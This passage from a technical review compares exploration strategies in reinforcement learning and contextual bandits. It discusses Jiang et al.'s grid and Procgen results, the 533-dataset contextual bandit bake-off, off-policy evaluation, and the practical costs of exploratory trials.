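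In a second experiment, Su and colleagues tested how the supply of videos affects users' experience by removing part of the collection for some users. Together, the two experiments suggest that exploration helps users by enlarging the set of videos worth recommending. This evidence is indirect, because the removed videos may not resemble the ones that exploration would add.

They also ran a test that comes closer to measuring exploitation after exploration. Thompson sampling collected the training data, but the system that served users only exploited. The gains grew over three months, as we would expect if the benefit comes from learning, and a test of a week or two would have missed most of it.

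### Unseen levels

An agent may also exploit its knowledge in a situation it never met in training. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) begins with a grid of 25 squares. In training, the agent always started in one corner and the goal was at the other end of the same row, so the best route stayed in that row. In the test, the agent started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

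Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each square. One explored with epsilon-greedy and the other with a UCB bonus for rarely tried actions. In the test, both took the action with the highest estimate. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, with 100 runs per setting.

The UCB and epsilon-greedy agents both quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the UCB agent reliably took the best route, while the epsilon-greedy agent did much worse and varied a lot between runs. This was true even at its best setting, which made 90% of its training moves at random. Testing only from the training corner would have shown hardly any difference between the two agents.

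An agent that learned its action probabilities directly, with an entropy bonus, came in between. But an epsilon-greedy agent also improved when it updated its estimates from whole episodes instead of single steps, so the entropy bonus may not explain this result.

For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues built EDE, an agent with an ensemble of five value estimates and a UCB bonus for disagreement between them. They tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generates new levels automatically. The agent trained on 200 levels of each game, and the score came from the full range of levels. EDE's median score was almost three times that of the same kind of agent with epsilon-greedy exploration. The results for single games varied enormously:

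| Game | PPO, a standard method | IDAAC, the strongest earlier method | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 3.7 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| Plunder | 5.2 | 23.3 | 4.9 |
| Chaser | 3.5 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE only on Bigfish, whereas IDAAC's settings were specific to each game. They suggest that the games on which EDE failed require long-range planning, which is hard for agents that act on value estimates, even if they explore more.

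On Crafter, a survival game with randomly generated worlds, EDE explored by Thompson sampling and scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, the agent it was based on. Crafter's score counts what the agent achieves in its training episodes, so this result measures performance during exploration.

These were record results for agents of this type in 2023. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) noted that most work on exploration still aimed at higher scores in games where rewards are hard to find. The DeepSea and Atari results are of that kind and don't show how an agent would perform in an environment it has never seen.

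### Greedy rules on more than 500 data sets

The main evidence against deliberate exploration comes from *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018), which scored agents while they learned. The study turned 533 ordinary data sets into bandit problems. The agent sees an example, such as a medical record, and chooses one of the possible labels. It learns only whether that label was right, and its score is its average loss over the whole run.

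The greedy rule competed with epsilon-greedy and three other rules:

- RegCB considers all the reward models that fit the past data nearly as well as the best one, and acts on the most favourable prediction.
- Cover-NU trains several policies to differ from one another and randomises among their choices.
- Bagging approximates Thompson sampling with policies trained on random resamples of the data.

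The table gives the number of data sets on which the greedy rule did significantly better, minus the number on which it did significantly worse:

| Greedy rule against | Same settings for every data set (330 data sets) | Settings tuned to each data set (530) |
|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −7 | −30 |
| Cover-NU | +10 | −93 |
| Bagging | +50 | −22 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +54 | +58 |

RegCB did best overall, with the greedy rule a close second. These counts are lower than the over 400 out of 524 data sets that Bastani and colleagues cite, probably because they include only significant differences. The right-hand column favours methods with many settings to tune, and the greedy rule has few. The left-hand column is more realistic, because a real system can rarely be tuned in advance on the data it will be used on.

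The way losses are coded can unintentionally make even a greedy agent optimistic. If a right answer has a loss of −1 and a wrong one 0, an agent whose predictions start at 0 predicts that untried labels are wrong. If the losses are 0 and 1 instead, it predicts that they are right, so it tries them. The greedy rule did significantly better with the first, pessimistic coding on 136 data sets and worse on 42. On the 64 largest data sets, the counts were 19 and 12, so this early optimism did less harm in longer runs.

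Bietti and colleagues also tested how well the records left after learning can be used to estimate how a new policy would have done. The standard method multiplies each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of choosing that action, then divides by the agent's probability of choosing it. Suppose two actions give average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, so a policy that picks between them with equal probability earns 0.5. If a greedy agent only ever chose the first action, the estimate for that policy is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, because the second action never appears in the records. An epsilon-greedy agent's records give 0.5 on average. In the experiments, records from the greedy rule, RegCB and Cover-NU gave poor estimates. Epsilon-greedy had some of the worst scores during learning, but its records gave much better estimates.

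### When the exploration paid off

The length of use after learning matters most when the agent can reuse what it learns many times, as with a video that millions of people may watch or a reward model that will train a whole language model. But a long run didn't by itself favour deliberate exploration in Bietti and colleagues' study, because a greedy agent also learns from a long stream of varied examples. On the 43 test data sets with at least 10,000 examples, the greedy rule still beat bagging by a net 10 data sets and trailed RegCB by only 3.

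Jiang and colleagues' grid lacked that variety because every training episode began in the same square, so the agent had to create its own by exploring. In the language-model experiments, passive sampling already produced varied data, but selective exploration still needed far fewer queries. Varied data are therefore not always enough, because most possible comparisons provide little information about which response is best.

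Experiments on Procgen directly test how good the uncertainty estimates need to be. The same screen can be worth different amounts in different levels, and the agent doesn't know which level it is in, so some uncertainty about the screen's value remains however much data it collects. When Jiang and colleagues gave a simple agent a bonus for its total uncertainty, it did worse than with plain epsilon-greedy exploration. A bonus for only the uncertainty that more data could reduce did better than epsilon-greedy. Giving 64 parallel copies of the agent bonuses of different sizes improved the results further, but varied copies without the uncertainty estimates did worse than a single bonus for reducible uncertainty. Five networks take about 2.4 times as long to train as one, though three did about as well as five.

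The studies differ most in the consequences of a bad trial. A paid rater charges the same to read a bad response as a good one, so exploration in the language-model experiments adds almost no expense beyond the queries. Bastani and colleagues point out that exploration in a clinical trial can be unethical. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* adds that random exploration is often expensive in industry and that its value there seems limited. A chatbot that learned from its own users would fall in between, since a user who receives an exploratory answer may have needed a good one. Neither language-model study measures that loss, because both used simulated raters.
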